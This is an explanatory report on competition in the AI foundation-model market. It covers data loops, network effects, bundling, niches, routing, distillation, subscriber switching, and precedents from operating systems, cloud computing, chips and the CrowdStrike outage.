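A developer with more customers can collect more usage data, which helps it improve its product and attract still more customers. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) distinguish two versions of this loop. In across-user learning, one customer's data improves the product for everyone, as when drivers' phones help Google Maps predict traffic. In within-user learning, the data improves the product only for that customer, as when a thermostat learns one household's habits.

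Hagiu and Wright model two firms that repeatedly compete on price. Each firm's product has a basic value to customers, plus an extra amount that grows with past sales up to some ceiling. With across-user learning, whichever firm wins the first period wins all the later ones. Within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave, but it doesn't help the firm attract new ones. The two kinds of learning have the strongest effect together, because customers know they will become attached to whichever product they choose, so they want the one that others will also choose and improve. Hagiu and Wright think this probably helps Google in search, even though trying Bing is free.

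A firm that starts with less data can still win the first period. Suppose an incumbent's product is worth 14 to each customer and can't improve further, while a newcomer's is worth 9 but would be worth 17 after one period of sales. If both have the same running cost and the incumbent charges only that, the newcomer has to lose 5 per customer to win the first period. Patient investors would fund this loss, because the newcomer can then make a profit of 3 per customer in every later period.

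Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give several other reasons why data may not protect a leader:

- The first customers may teach a firm most of what it needs to know. Smart thermostats learn quickly, and the pioneer, Nest, now has strong competitors.
- Old data may lose its value before the firm can benefit from it.
- Rivals may copy an improvement that they can see, or buy similar data elsewhere.

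The loop lasts longer when rare cases matter. A self-driving car that handles only 99 per cent of situations isn't safe enough to sell, so data from many more miles of driving remain valuable.

There is little evidence that this loop is strong for foundation models. Korinek and Vipra say that user data isn't the main source of improvements, and most pre-training text has come from the public web. That could change as public text runs short. They cite a finding that 79 per cent of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, whereas Google can train on YouTube and xAI on posts from X. But that data comes from older products, so the advantage it gives Google and xAI isn't evidence that having more chatbot users leads to a better chatbot.

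A company that builds products on someone else's AI model also learns from using it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a two-period economic model. In the first period, a company adapts an established developer's AI model, for instance to make a coding assistant, and learns how it behaves. In the second, a rival developer offers an equally capable AI model, and the company decides whether to switch.

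A company's experience with an established developer's models makes that developer's next model cheaper to adapt, but any tools and technical details the developer has published make a rival's model cheaper to adapt too. Suppose experience divides the cost of adapting the established developer's model by 1.3, and the published material divides the cost for the rival's model by 1.2. If everything else is equal, the company stays with the established developer. But if some of its experience also carries over to the rival's model and divides that cost by a further 1.15, the rival's cost is divided by 1.2 × 1.15 = 1.38 in total, and the company switches.

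Xu and colleagues find that this carry-over makes it harder for the established developer to keep the company as a customer. They also show how the developer might respond, depending on how much experience matters. If experience matters little, the developer charges a high fee, publishes as much as possible and lets the company leave. If it matters more, the developer publishes less to make switching harder. If it matters a great deal, the developer lowers the fee so that the company uses the model more and becomes more dependent on it.

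All this is theory, and nobody has yet established how much experience carries over between real models. Xu and colleagues suggest comparing teams that have had different amounts of practice with one model. The answer probably varies, because a company that has tuned hundreds of tests to one model's quirks would lose more by switching than one that sends plain requests to whichever model is cheapest.

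### Early leads and network effects

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how small early events can decide which product takes over a market. In his 1989 model, customers arrive in random order and choose between two products. Suppose half value product A 10 points more than product B, half value B 10 points more than A, and every past customer adds one point to the value of the product they chose. At first, everyone picks their favourite. But once A happens to be 11 customers ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer B choose A, so A's lead grows with every new customer.

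When two products compete and each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, one always takes over eventually, and it need not be the better one. Arthur called this effect increasing returns. If new customers did not make a product more attractive, or if they stopped doing so after the first few, the two products could share the market indefinitely.

Network effects are the best-known source of increasing returns. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little directly when someone else signs up. Korinek and Vipra therefore consider network effects much weaker for foundation models than for social media or online marketplaces.

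Indirect network effects are more plausible. Within a year of OpenAI letting users customise ChatGPT, they had created more than a hundred thousand versions, some linked to other companies' services. If people chose ChatGPT for those services, and companies built the services because so many people used ChatGPT, it would begin to work like an app store. The history of other software makes this a reasonable guess, but we can't tell from the number of customised versions whether they keep anyone from leaving.

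### Bundling and vertical integration

Companies that already sell popular software can add AI to it. Google has put its models into Gmail and Google Docs, and Microsoft has put AI into Office. An office worker whose word processor includes an assistant at no extra charge may turn down a better one that costs $20 a month, because it would have to be worth at least $20 a month more to her than the one she already has.

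Companies clearly bundle AI with other products, but the effect on market shares is harder to establish. At the end of 2023, Microsoft had about 30 per cent of spending on generative AI, mostly through products that ran on OpenAI's models. ChatGPT had another 39 per cent. Microsoft's share suggests that an existing customer base is valuable, though the quality of GPT-4 may explain much of that share. Bundling also need not favour the bundler's own models, since both sellers relied on OpenAI's. It becomes less effective when the included assistant is bad enough that people will pay for another.

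Vertical integration means owning several stages of production. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres, trains Gemini and sells products that use it. A developer that rents computing power pays a price that includes the profit margins of the cloud company and the chip maker, but Google can avoid some of those margins. Customers may benefit if it passes on the saving.

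An integrated company can also harm competition by refusing to supply its rivals, charging them more or making them wait. When Korinek and Vipra were writing, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models, so it could have used that position to weaken OpenAI. The OECD adds that developers could give favoured companies earlier access to their best models.

Ownership links and supply contracts are well documented in AI, but these sources describe the refusal to supply rivals mainly as a risk. The same links can also help competitors survive. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic, which competes with Google's own models. Whether integration reduces the number of developers depends partly on whether the large technology companies prefer to finance several developers or favour their own.

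### Korinek and Vipra's case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra expect these forces to work together. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. For a while investors cover the developers' losses, because each developer hopes to be among the survivors. When the money runs out, most leave or sell, and the rest can raise their prices. The survivors' scale, their data and their users' habits then make it hard for new developers to enter. Korinek and Vipra also think a leader could use its own AI to speed up its research, which might widen its lead.

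Among digital platforms such as search engines and social networks, years of fierce competition often ended with one or two dominant companies. Of the forces behind this pattern, economies of scale apply most clearly to AI, since training costs are large and visible. Korinek and Vipra themselves say that the data loop and network effects apply less well. Users' habit of staying with a familiar product falls in between. In late 2024, OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals, though their models were nearly as good. This is consistent with people being slow to switch, but a better-known brand could have produced the same result.

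Korinek and Vipra's argument depends on at least three assumptions. The first is that training costs will rise faster than developers' expected revenue, though they say it is unclear whether this will happen. The second is that enough customers will want the most capable model rather than a cheaper one. The third is that followers will be unable to copy the leaders quickly at low cost.

Events have already cast doubt on the third assumption once. In September 2023, the first draft of their paper described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outranked the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money could still catch up with the leaders.

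There were also early signs of consolidation. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, including its co-founders, and agreed to pay $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of leading models was an important reason for all three deals. Inflection still existed, so the number of owners did not change, but most of the people who might have trained its next model now worked for Microsoft.

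## What keeps rival AI systems in business

New suppliers kept entering the AI market throughout 2025. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to hundreds of models. It offered models from 43 organisations at the start of the year and from 85 by December. Of these, 75 released open-weight models. The other ten kept their parameters secret, and the number of such organisations had not grown since April.

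An ecologist would look for two reasons why rival AI developers survive. They may have separate niches, which protect even a developer that is weaker overall. Or they may be so evenly matched that the strongest takes a long time to drive out the rest. There is evidence for both, but many of the niches are less secure than they look, because one developer can fill several of them.

### Customers who want different things

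The clearest niche is for models that are cheaper and less capable than the best. Demirer and colleagues compared each model's score on a combined index of eight tests with the amount of text it processed. In late 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but about 90 per cent of the text went to models that scored 0.6 or less. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, while people who wanted translations used models that averaged 0.32. The translation users paid 17 cents per million tokens (word fragments) of input.

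Many customers use less capable models than the best available. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that most organisations are held back by their own procedures, data and internal politics, so a six-month-old model is nearly as useful to them as the newest one.

Price and test scores don't fully explain which models customers choose. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with the same score, yet their share of the text on OpenRouter rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to just 45 per cent in August, and fell back to 25 per cent by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that many customers still pay more for closed models because the tests may miss some abilities, or because customers worry about privacy, reputation and support.

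Different models also lead in different tasks. Google's models were the most used in just over half of OpenRouter's twelve categories, which include law, health and marketing. Programmers preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet line took users mainly from older Sonnet models, which suggests those users wanted something other developers didn't offer.

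These leads were short. None of the ten most used models of December 2025 had existed in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year. Hutchinson thought this kind of alternation could keep many species of algae alive. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and about half of their use is programming, so older and more cautious businesses may change models less often.

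Consumer apps appear to have niches too. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues followed seven AI assistants in the app stores from May 2023 to December 2025 (*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*). ChatGPT had by far the most users, Gemini supported Google's other products, and Claude had fewer users but earned much more from each. A big launch by one developer usually coincided with growth in the whole category, and there was little sign that the leading assistants took users from each other. However, rivals can all grow in an expanding market even if they want the same customers. The researchers themselves warn that this coexistence may fade as growth slows and capital becomes scarcer, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business in *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026).

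Low prices and broad language support do little to keep rival systems in business. According to *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), most people never notice which chatbot is cheaper because they use the free versions. American models used to support more languages than Chinese ones, but Chinese developers have largely caught up.

Privacy is a stronger reason to choose a different model. A hospital may not want to send patients' records to another company's computers, and it can run an open-weight model on its own. ZURB's *The Frontier Model Is No Longer Your Default* describes how to read scanned invoices locally with Gemma 4, which Google DeepMind released in April 2026. But Google also makes Gemini, one of the leading closed models, so the demand for local models keeps open-weight models in use but doesn't necessarily support another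 developer.

Customers who compete with each other may even prefer a model because their rivals don't use it. Suppose two advertising agencies use the same model and get the same idea, which would earn $10,000 for one agency alone but only $5,000 each if they share the market. An agency would do better with a second model whose best idea is worth $6,000, as long as nobody else has it. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) uses game theory to study this kind of competition. It finds that stronger competition makes producers' work more varied, though still less varied than would be best, and that a model with excellent test results can do badly once its users have to compete. Competition among customers would therefore protect unusual models in creative work, but it wouldn't help them much in bookkeeping, where every customer wants the same right answer.

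### Governments that want their own models

A government can create a niche for a domestic developer by paying for its model or by keeping foreign models out. The developer can then survive even if its model is not as good as the world's best.

One reason governments do this is that a foreign supplier can cut them off. When Chinese software developers lost access to OpenAI's models, they moved rapidly to domestic ones, according to CCIA's *New Economic Report Finds Dynamic Competition Across the GenAI Stack in APAC*. CCIA, a technology industry lobby, presents the episode as evidence that switching is easy. Chinese model developers also gained customers whom OpenAI could no longer serve.

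Even a domestic supplier can refuse a government's terms. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that governments will therefore favour open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw a model once the government has its own copy of the parameters.

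The two largest AI powers already support open models. Daniels and Dohmen (2026) note in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that the American and Chinese action plans both call for them, partly to gain influence abroad. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems* that American restrictions on chip exports raised the cost of developing Chinese AI, but also increased the value to China of open models that people could adapt locally.

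A national model can still depend heavily on a foreign one. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so a government with a modest budget might fine-tune an open-weight model from China or the United States. The government would control its own copy, but this would add an owner without adding a new model family, and the copy could inherit any fault in the original.

### RAND's model of how AI spreads

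The research institute RAND tried to predict whether such differences between customers can last. Its working paper *Multi-Ecosystem Competition in Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Diffusion* (April 2026) starts from the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict sales of new products. In the Bass model, some people adopt a product independently and others copy those who already have it:

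new adopters = (p + qF) × (M − A)

Here M is the number of potential adopters, A is the number who have adopted so far, F is the fraction who have adopted (A/M), p is the rate of independent adoption, and q is the strength of imitation. If there are 1,000 companies, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, then 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 adopt in the first year. Once 300 have adopted, imitation raises the yearly figure to (0.03 + 0.12) × 700 = 105. Once 800 have adopted, only 200 are left, and the figure drops to (0.03 + 0.32) × 200 = 70.

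The original Bass model of product adoption has a single product and assumes that nobody who adopts it leaves. According to *The AI market is unlikely to settle into a simple winner-take-all outcome*, a summary that ChatGPT wrote for the blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, RAND's version lets users switch between competing AI "ecosystems". In this version, the main influence on adoption is "relative net value", meaning what a system is worth to a user, minus its price and other burdens, such as installation, compared with the alternatives. Worth includes reliability and legal compliance as well as ability.

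These invented figures show how two systems could then grow side by side:

| Customer | Expensive system (costs 40) | Cheap system (costs 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Worth 100, net value 60 | Worth 50, net value 45 | Expensive |
| Small shop | Worth 45, net value 5 | Worth 30, net value 25 | Cheap |

RAND concludes that expensive, cheap and specialised systems can each keep a separate group of customers. An early lead helps only while the product stays good enough, and switching costs delay customers' moves to a rival but don't prevent them. RAND also warns that a government could harm its own developers by subsidising AI adoption in general, because popular foreign systems might gain most of the new users.

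This is a better argument for the survival of several products than of several developers. In the example, the seller of the expensive system could release a cheap version and serve both the bank and the shop. Google already sells small "Flash" models as well as larger ones. A separate developer is safe only if the leader can't make a cheap version or doesn't think it worth the trouble.

### Sending each question to a different model

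An excellent specialist model can still find no customers, because most people want one assistant for everything. Suppose a general model answers 90 per cent of all questions correctly, while a legal model gets 97 per cent of legal questions right but only 60 per cent of others. If one question in twenty is about law, the legal model answers about 62 per cent of all questions correctly, and hardly anyone would choose it as their only model.

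A router changes this by choosing a model for each question. It sends the legal questions to the legal model and the rest to the general one. The overall score rises only slightly, from 90 to 90.35 per cent, but the legal model gets 5 per cent of the usage instead of almost none.

In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose a router that chooses among thousands of existing models. Other models act as "judges", each scoring the candidates on one quality, such as factual accuracy or legality. The router uses these scores to pick a model before any of them answers, or it collects several answers and keeps the best. The researchers think this would reward small developers who do one thing well. Several of them work for Martian, a company that builds routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

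Businesses already use simple forms of routing among AI models and the companies that run them. OpenRouter can choose among companies that run the same model by price or speed, and can switch to a backup model when one fails. RBC Wealth Management's *The commoditization of AI models and compute* reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sends routine work to cheaper models and keeps the best ones for the hardest tasks. Coinbase's chief executive says this has kept spending roughly flat while use has grown.

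Routers can also quickly take a niche away from a specialist model. If the general model's next version gets 98 per cent of legal questions right, the router could move all the legal work back to it the same day, whereas a law firm that had chosen the specialist itself might have stayed with it for years. And the owner of a popular router can decide which developers get customers. Demirer and colleagues knew of no aggregator except OpenRouter with substantial business use. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose that companies with this gatekeeping power should have to treat similar buyers alike and disclose how they route requests.

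### How followers catch up

Rivals also survive because a leader's advantages don't stay exclusive for long. Sytsma explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) that once a developer has demonstrated an ability, reproducing it becomes cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is one of the most direct ways for a follower to catch up with the leader. A million answers at one cent each would cost $10,000. The follower still needs a decent base model, and the leader can block suspicious accounts. The follower also has to wait until the leader's model is available, so distillation alone is a poor way to overtake the leader.

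Published methods also help rival developers compete. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* attributes the low cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 largely to published techniques. The model has 671 billion parameters but activates only the 37 billion it needs at each step. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which takes less computing power. It helped its competitors by describing both techniques in public reports.

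Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but this doesn't always help the developers that are behind. The richest developers can offer the highest salaries. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, their expertise moved from a small developer to a much larger company.

Open-weight models save a newcomer the most work by letting it start with a finished model. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, the best of them performed as well as commercial models on most tasks by early 2026. They may still lag on the hardest tasks, and outsiders can't compare them with any stronger models that developers haven't released.

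Older AI abilities become cheap very fast. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, and that the price of matching newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, has if anything fallen faster. The OECD reports a much smaller fall, of nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, in its price index for language models of comparable quality. The first figure tracks the cheapest model at one fixed level of ability, while the OECD's index covers the market as a whole.

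All this makes developers more equal, but it also makes them easier to replace.

### What paying subscribers do

Card payments are one way to check how replaceable the leading chatbots are. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, searched anonymous records of 114 billion transactions by 174 million American consumers, from January 2021 to April 2026, for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, adds that their main analysis used only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million people. This made the records more likely to include each person's main card.

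In April 2026 about 2.9 per cent of consumers paid for at least one of the four services, with 2.4 per cent paying for OpenAI's and 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's. Nearly all subscribers had basic plans costing $30 a month or less. People earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people.

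Egan and colleagues found three signs that subscribers see little difference between the services and can switch easily:

- **Few subscribers stay.** Depending on the developer, only 20 to 45 per cent were still paying after a year.
- **Fewer pay for two services.** Paying for several at once was common, but it declined as each service gained more abilities.
- **New models trigger switching.** More people changed services around the time of a major release.

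The retention figures are the hardest to interpret. Someone who stops paying OpenAI may have gone to Anthropic, moved to the free version or given up on chatbots. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, compares them with a median of 91 per cent for business software, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The business figure also measures revenue rather than customers. The switching around new releases is better evidence, because it links people's choices to what rivals were offering.

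Egan and colleagues then built a statistical model of demand to separate two reasons why someone might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude. She may simply like AI, in which case she might drop ChatGPT if Claude became cheaper. Or each service may make the other more useful to her, in which case a cheaper Claude could make her more likely to keep ChatGPT. Following the same people over several years makes it possible to tell the two reasons apart.

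Egan and colleagues find that people differ a lot in how much they value chatbots but much less in which developer they prefer, and someone who values OpenAI's product tends to value Anthropic's too. Customers are very sensitive to price, and a second service adds less and less for someone who already has one. In ecological terms, niche overlap has been rising. Egan and colleagues conclude that developers will struggle to charge high prices unless one achieves a quality that the others can't match.

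The study leaves out free users and business accounts, and businesses may have more specific needs. Demirer and colleagues found that among firms using models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, the share using more than one in a given month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025. But most of those firms still did over 90 per cent of their work with one model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than relying on several. OpenAI's models were also the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so many firms using two models probably got both from OpenAI.

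The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A company that needs a model for one job can test a dozen on that job and notice small differences, while a person who wants help with emails, recipes and homework may find any good chatbot acceptable. The business data also end earlier, so the leading models may have become more alike after that.

### When low prices drive developers out

Close substitutes are good for customers, at least at first. If ChatGPT becomes too expensive, subscribers can move to Claude or Gemini. But developers also have to pay for their next models, so the market may not stay competitive.

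Suppose four developers each have 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month. Running the service costs $10 a month per subscriber, and each developer spends $1 billion a year on new models. Each has $1.2 billion a year left after running costs, so it makes a profit of $200 million. If competition pushes the price down to $15, each has only $600 million left and loses $400 million a year. If two developers then leave and the other two split their subscribers equally, each survivor has $1.2 billion again, but price competition has halved the number of developers.

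Heavier use makes this worse. Yumei Dou, whose company invests in AI businesses, told Lisa that competition limits what developers can charge for chatbots while each customer uses them more. If the running cost in the example rose to $12, two developers would have only $720 million each, and the market could support only one.

Lower prices might pay for themselves if customers used far more AI as a result. Demirer and colleagues' best estimate is that when one supplier of a model cuts its price by 10 per cent, use of its service rises by only slightly more than 10 per cent in the short run, so its revenue barely changes even though it has to handle more usage. Use could rise more over several years, as companies build new products around cheap AI.

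AI developers rely on different sources of money. Chatbot subscriptions brought in about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 but only about 20 per cent of Anthropic's, and Google can cover losses with profits from its other businesses. Developers can also try to make their products harder to replace. In 2026 Google began connecting Gemini to people's Gmail, photos and YouTube history, a feature that developers without such services can't easily copy.

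If investors lose patience with several developers at once, the remaining ones could buy their rivals cheaply. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares this to the aftermath of the American railway boom and thinks dominant companies could absorb the others unless regulators act first. Egan and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because they show that developers had little power to raise prices for subscribers while four large developers were competing for them.

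### A utility with many suppliers

Some people expect AI models to become a utility like electricity, which customers buy without caring who produced it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* takes this view, arguing that training a large model no longer gives a developer a lasting advantage because open-weight models are good enough for most purposes. It predicts that the important business will be running models cheaply and reliably.

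The main reply is that identical products don't require many producers. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, separates the two questions and describes four possible futures:

| | Cheap to build a competitive model | Expensive to build a competitive model |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | "Generic AI": many companies catch up, as makers of generic drugs do when a patent expires | "Brent Crude AI": models are as alike as barrels of oil, but only giant companies can afford to produce them |
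| **Models stay different** | "Specialized Frontiers": developers lead in separate fields where they have data that others lack | "Big AI": a few large companies keep well ahead of everyone else |

The utility view assumes the first of these futures. The rapidly falling cost of older abilities and the progress of open-weight models support it. But for customers who always want the newest model, "Brent Crude AI" or "Big AI" fits better, because the cost of training the most advanced models is still rising and few developers can afford it.

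A market with many suppliers can still have very few models. Between November 2024 and December 2025, the number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers grew from 27 to 90, and 14 open-weight models were each available from at least ten of them. Companies that offer the same model compete on price and speed. A customer who switches between them may get faster service, but the model will have the same faults.

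These companies can charge low prices partly because they didn't pay to train the models. If competition pushes prices down to running costs, no money is left for the developer, who needs another reason to keep publishing models. A government may sponsor them to gain influence abroad, and a technology company may do so to weaken its rivals or sell more of its other products. If these sponsors stop, the existing models will remain available, but the supply of new ones could shrink quickly.

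Even in "Generic AI", Gahntz expects Europe to depend on foreign companies for data centres and chips. In all four futures, the companies that provide chips and computing power do well.

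## Concentration in software, cloud computing and chips

Software, cloud computing and chips are the industries most like AI. They also have high development costs, low costs for each additional copy and customers who dislike switching. All three have already gone through several rounds of competition and ended up with a few leaders, though some have far fewer than others.

The table shows each market's largest shares and its effective number of competitors (10,000 divided by the HHI). The operating-system figures come from StatCounter, as reported in Galov's *Mobile and Desktop Operating Systems Market Share*. The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group, as reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

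| Market | Largest shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop operating systems, September 2026 | Windows 76%, Apple 17%, Linux 5% | 1.6 |
| Mobile operating systems, September 2026 | Android 69%, iOS 31% | 1.7 |
| Web browsers, 2026 | Chrome 69%, Safari 16%, Edge 5% | 2.0 |
| Web search, 2025 | Google about 90% | 1.2 |
| Cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | about 7 |
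| AI chips, late 2026 | Nvidia about 60% of computing power | at most 2.8 |

Google leads three of these six markets, which nobody would notice by looking at them one at a time.

### Operating systems

Windows came to dominate the desktop market. People bought Windows computers because most programs ran on them, and companies wrote programs for Windows because most people had it. Windows has led since the early 1990s, and nine in ten desktops still ran it in June 2015, according to Fortune (2015).

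Windows' share today is lower, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the earlier and current figures come from different samples. StatCounter counts page views on the websites it tracks, not computers, and its figures can be badly wrong. In June 2026 it put Windows at 56.55 per cent, which Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* treated as a milestone. StatCounter later corrected the figure because it had misclassified a large amount of desktop traffic as "unknown".

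Smartphones did far more damage to Microsoft's position than any rival desktop system. Windows had more than 80 per cent of web use across all devices in about 2012, when Android had less than 2.4 per cent. By March 2017 Android was just ahead, with 37.93 per cent, according to the World Economic Forum's *The world's most popular operating system?* (2017). Microsoft kept its position on desktops, but its huge stock of desktop programs was little help on a phone. Google let phone makers use Android for free, while Apple kept iOS for its own phones. The two systems have shared the mobile market since the early 2010s, and app developers had little reason to write for a third.

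### Browsers and search

Microsoft's Internet Explorer had more than 90 per cent of the browser market in the early 2000s, largely because it came with Windows. Its lead lasted little more than a decade. Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006, and people could easily switch because other browsers were free and opened the same websites. Google's Chrome overtook it in 2012 and has led since, helped by promotion on Google's search page and by Android phones that come with Chrome installed.

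There are even fewer browser engines, the programs that turn a web page's code into what appears on the screen. Google built Chrome on Apple's engine, WebKit, and split off its own version, Blink, in 2013. Microsoft and Opera then gave up their own engines and adopted Google's. An engine is expensive to maintain, and web designers test their pages mainly on the popular ones, so a company with a less popular engine has to deal with pages that don't work properly.

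Chrome and Edge have different owners but mostly use the same engine, Blink, and together they account for about 74 per cent of browser use. Blink's exact share differs slightly, because Chrome on iPhones uses WebKit and several smaller browsers use Blink. Because Google publishes the code, a newcomer can launch a browser cheaply but has little reason to write its own engine. Open-weight models could have the same effect on AI.

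Google has led web search for more than twenty years. In August 2024 a US court ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly, finding that it handled 80 per cent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent in 2020. Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Data from users' searches also helped it improve its results, but the payments suggest that Google didn't expect quality alone to keep its users.

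### Cloud computing

Cloud companies rent out computers and storage over the internet. Amazon entered the business in 2006 and has led it for well over a decade without coming close to a monopoly. In the third quarter of 2021, Amazon had 33 per cent of the market, Microsoft 20 and Google 10, according to ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market*. Five years later, Amazon had lost seven points and Google had gained six, but the three companies' combined share had fallen only from 63 to 61 per cent. Quarterly spending had grown from $45 billion to $168 billion.

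The OECD gives a much higher combined share, 74 per cent for 2023, but that doesn't mean concentration has fallen since then. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives 61 per cent for the third quarter of 2023 too, but includes private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. In public cloud services alone, the top three had 72 per cent in late 2022, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy*. The OECD's source probably used a similarly narrow definition.

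The market is also more concentrated in some countries than worldwide. In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of cloud services, finding that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending on basic cloud infrastructure. Even at 30 per cent each, the two companies alone bring the UK's HHI to 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, compared with about 1,350 worldwide.

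The British investigators found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year. Switching is hard because a company may have to rewrite its software and pay a fee to take its data out. The investigators also found that Microsoft's licensing terms put rival clouds at a disadvantage. They recommended that the authority consider using its stronger powers over digital markets against Amazon and Microsoft.

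High building costs and customers' reluctance to switch providers explain why there are few large cloud companies, but not why there are three instead of one. One reason is probably that a company gains little when others use the same cloud, so Amazon's early lead didn't attract more customers the way Windows' popularity did. Microsoft and Google could also pay for their data centres with profits from other businesses. AI developers compete under similar conditions, so cloud computing seems a better precedent for them than desktop software.

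Newcomers can still enter the market when demand changes. SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in 2026, joined Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter with 3 per cent, as did Anthropic with 2 per cent. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

### Chips

Nvidia has dominated AI chips since the early 2010s, when researchers began training neural networks on its graphics processors (GPUs). It had 90 per cent of the GPU market in 2023, according to the OECD. *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) estimates that Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power. The two figures aren't comparable, because the second also covers AI chips that aren't GPUs, such as Google's TPUs.

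Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, reports that $107.6 billion of that revenue came from data centres. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, reports that Nvidia is also getting stronger in inference (running trained models), where many people expected cheaper chips to catch up first.

Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from software. Programmers have used its CUDA tools since 2007, and a company that switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite and retest programs that already work. Designing a new chip also takes years and a lot of money.

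The companies best able to bear those costs are Nvidia's largest customers. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Google now sells complete TPU systems to others, and these contributed meaningfully to its cloud unit's growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*). If Google takes customers from Nvidia, chip design will become less concentrated, but ownership of computing power may not. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

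Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon also depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their leading AI chips, so trouble at its factories would affect all four.

### What happened when shared software failed

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), the computer security expert Daniel Geer and six colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk. An attacker who found one flaw in Windows could use it against almost every computer, and each infected machine could infect others like it. They also argued that Microsoft tightly integrated its products to keep customers from leaving, which made the software more complicated and therefore gave it more flaws. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

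The CCIA, a technology lobby whose members included competitors of Microsoft, published the paper. Geer's employer, a security company that did work for Microsoft, dismissed him soon afterwards. Both sides had commercial interests, so later events are a better test of the argument.

The largest failure so far was caused by a mistake, not an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that used its Falcon software. The file made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list of 20, so Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines, hospitals and banks had to stop work, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

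CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often couldn't start up to receive the correction. Staff had to go from machine to machine and delete the file by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of its Windows installations were working again.

Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but the damage was great because many belonged to large organisations that did essential work. A supplier's overall market share can therefore be a poor guide to the harm it could do. Computers that ran Falcon on Linux or macOS kept working because the file was only for Windows. An airline with some check-in desks on another system could have kept those open, which supports the argument that Geer and his colleagues made.

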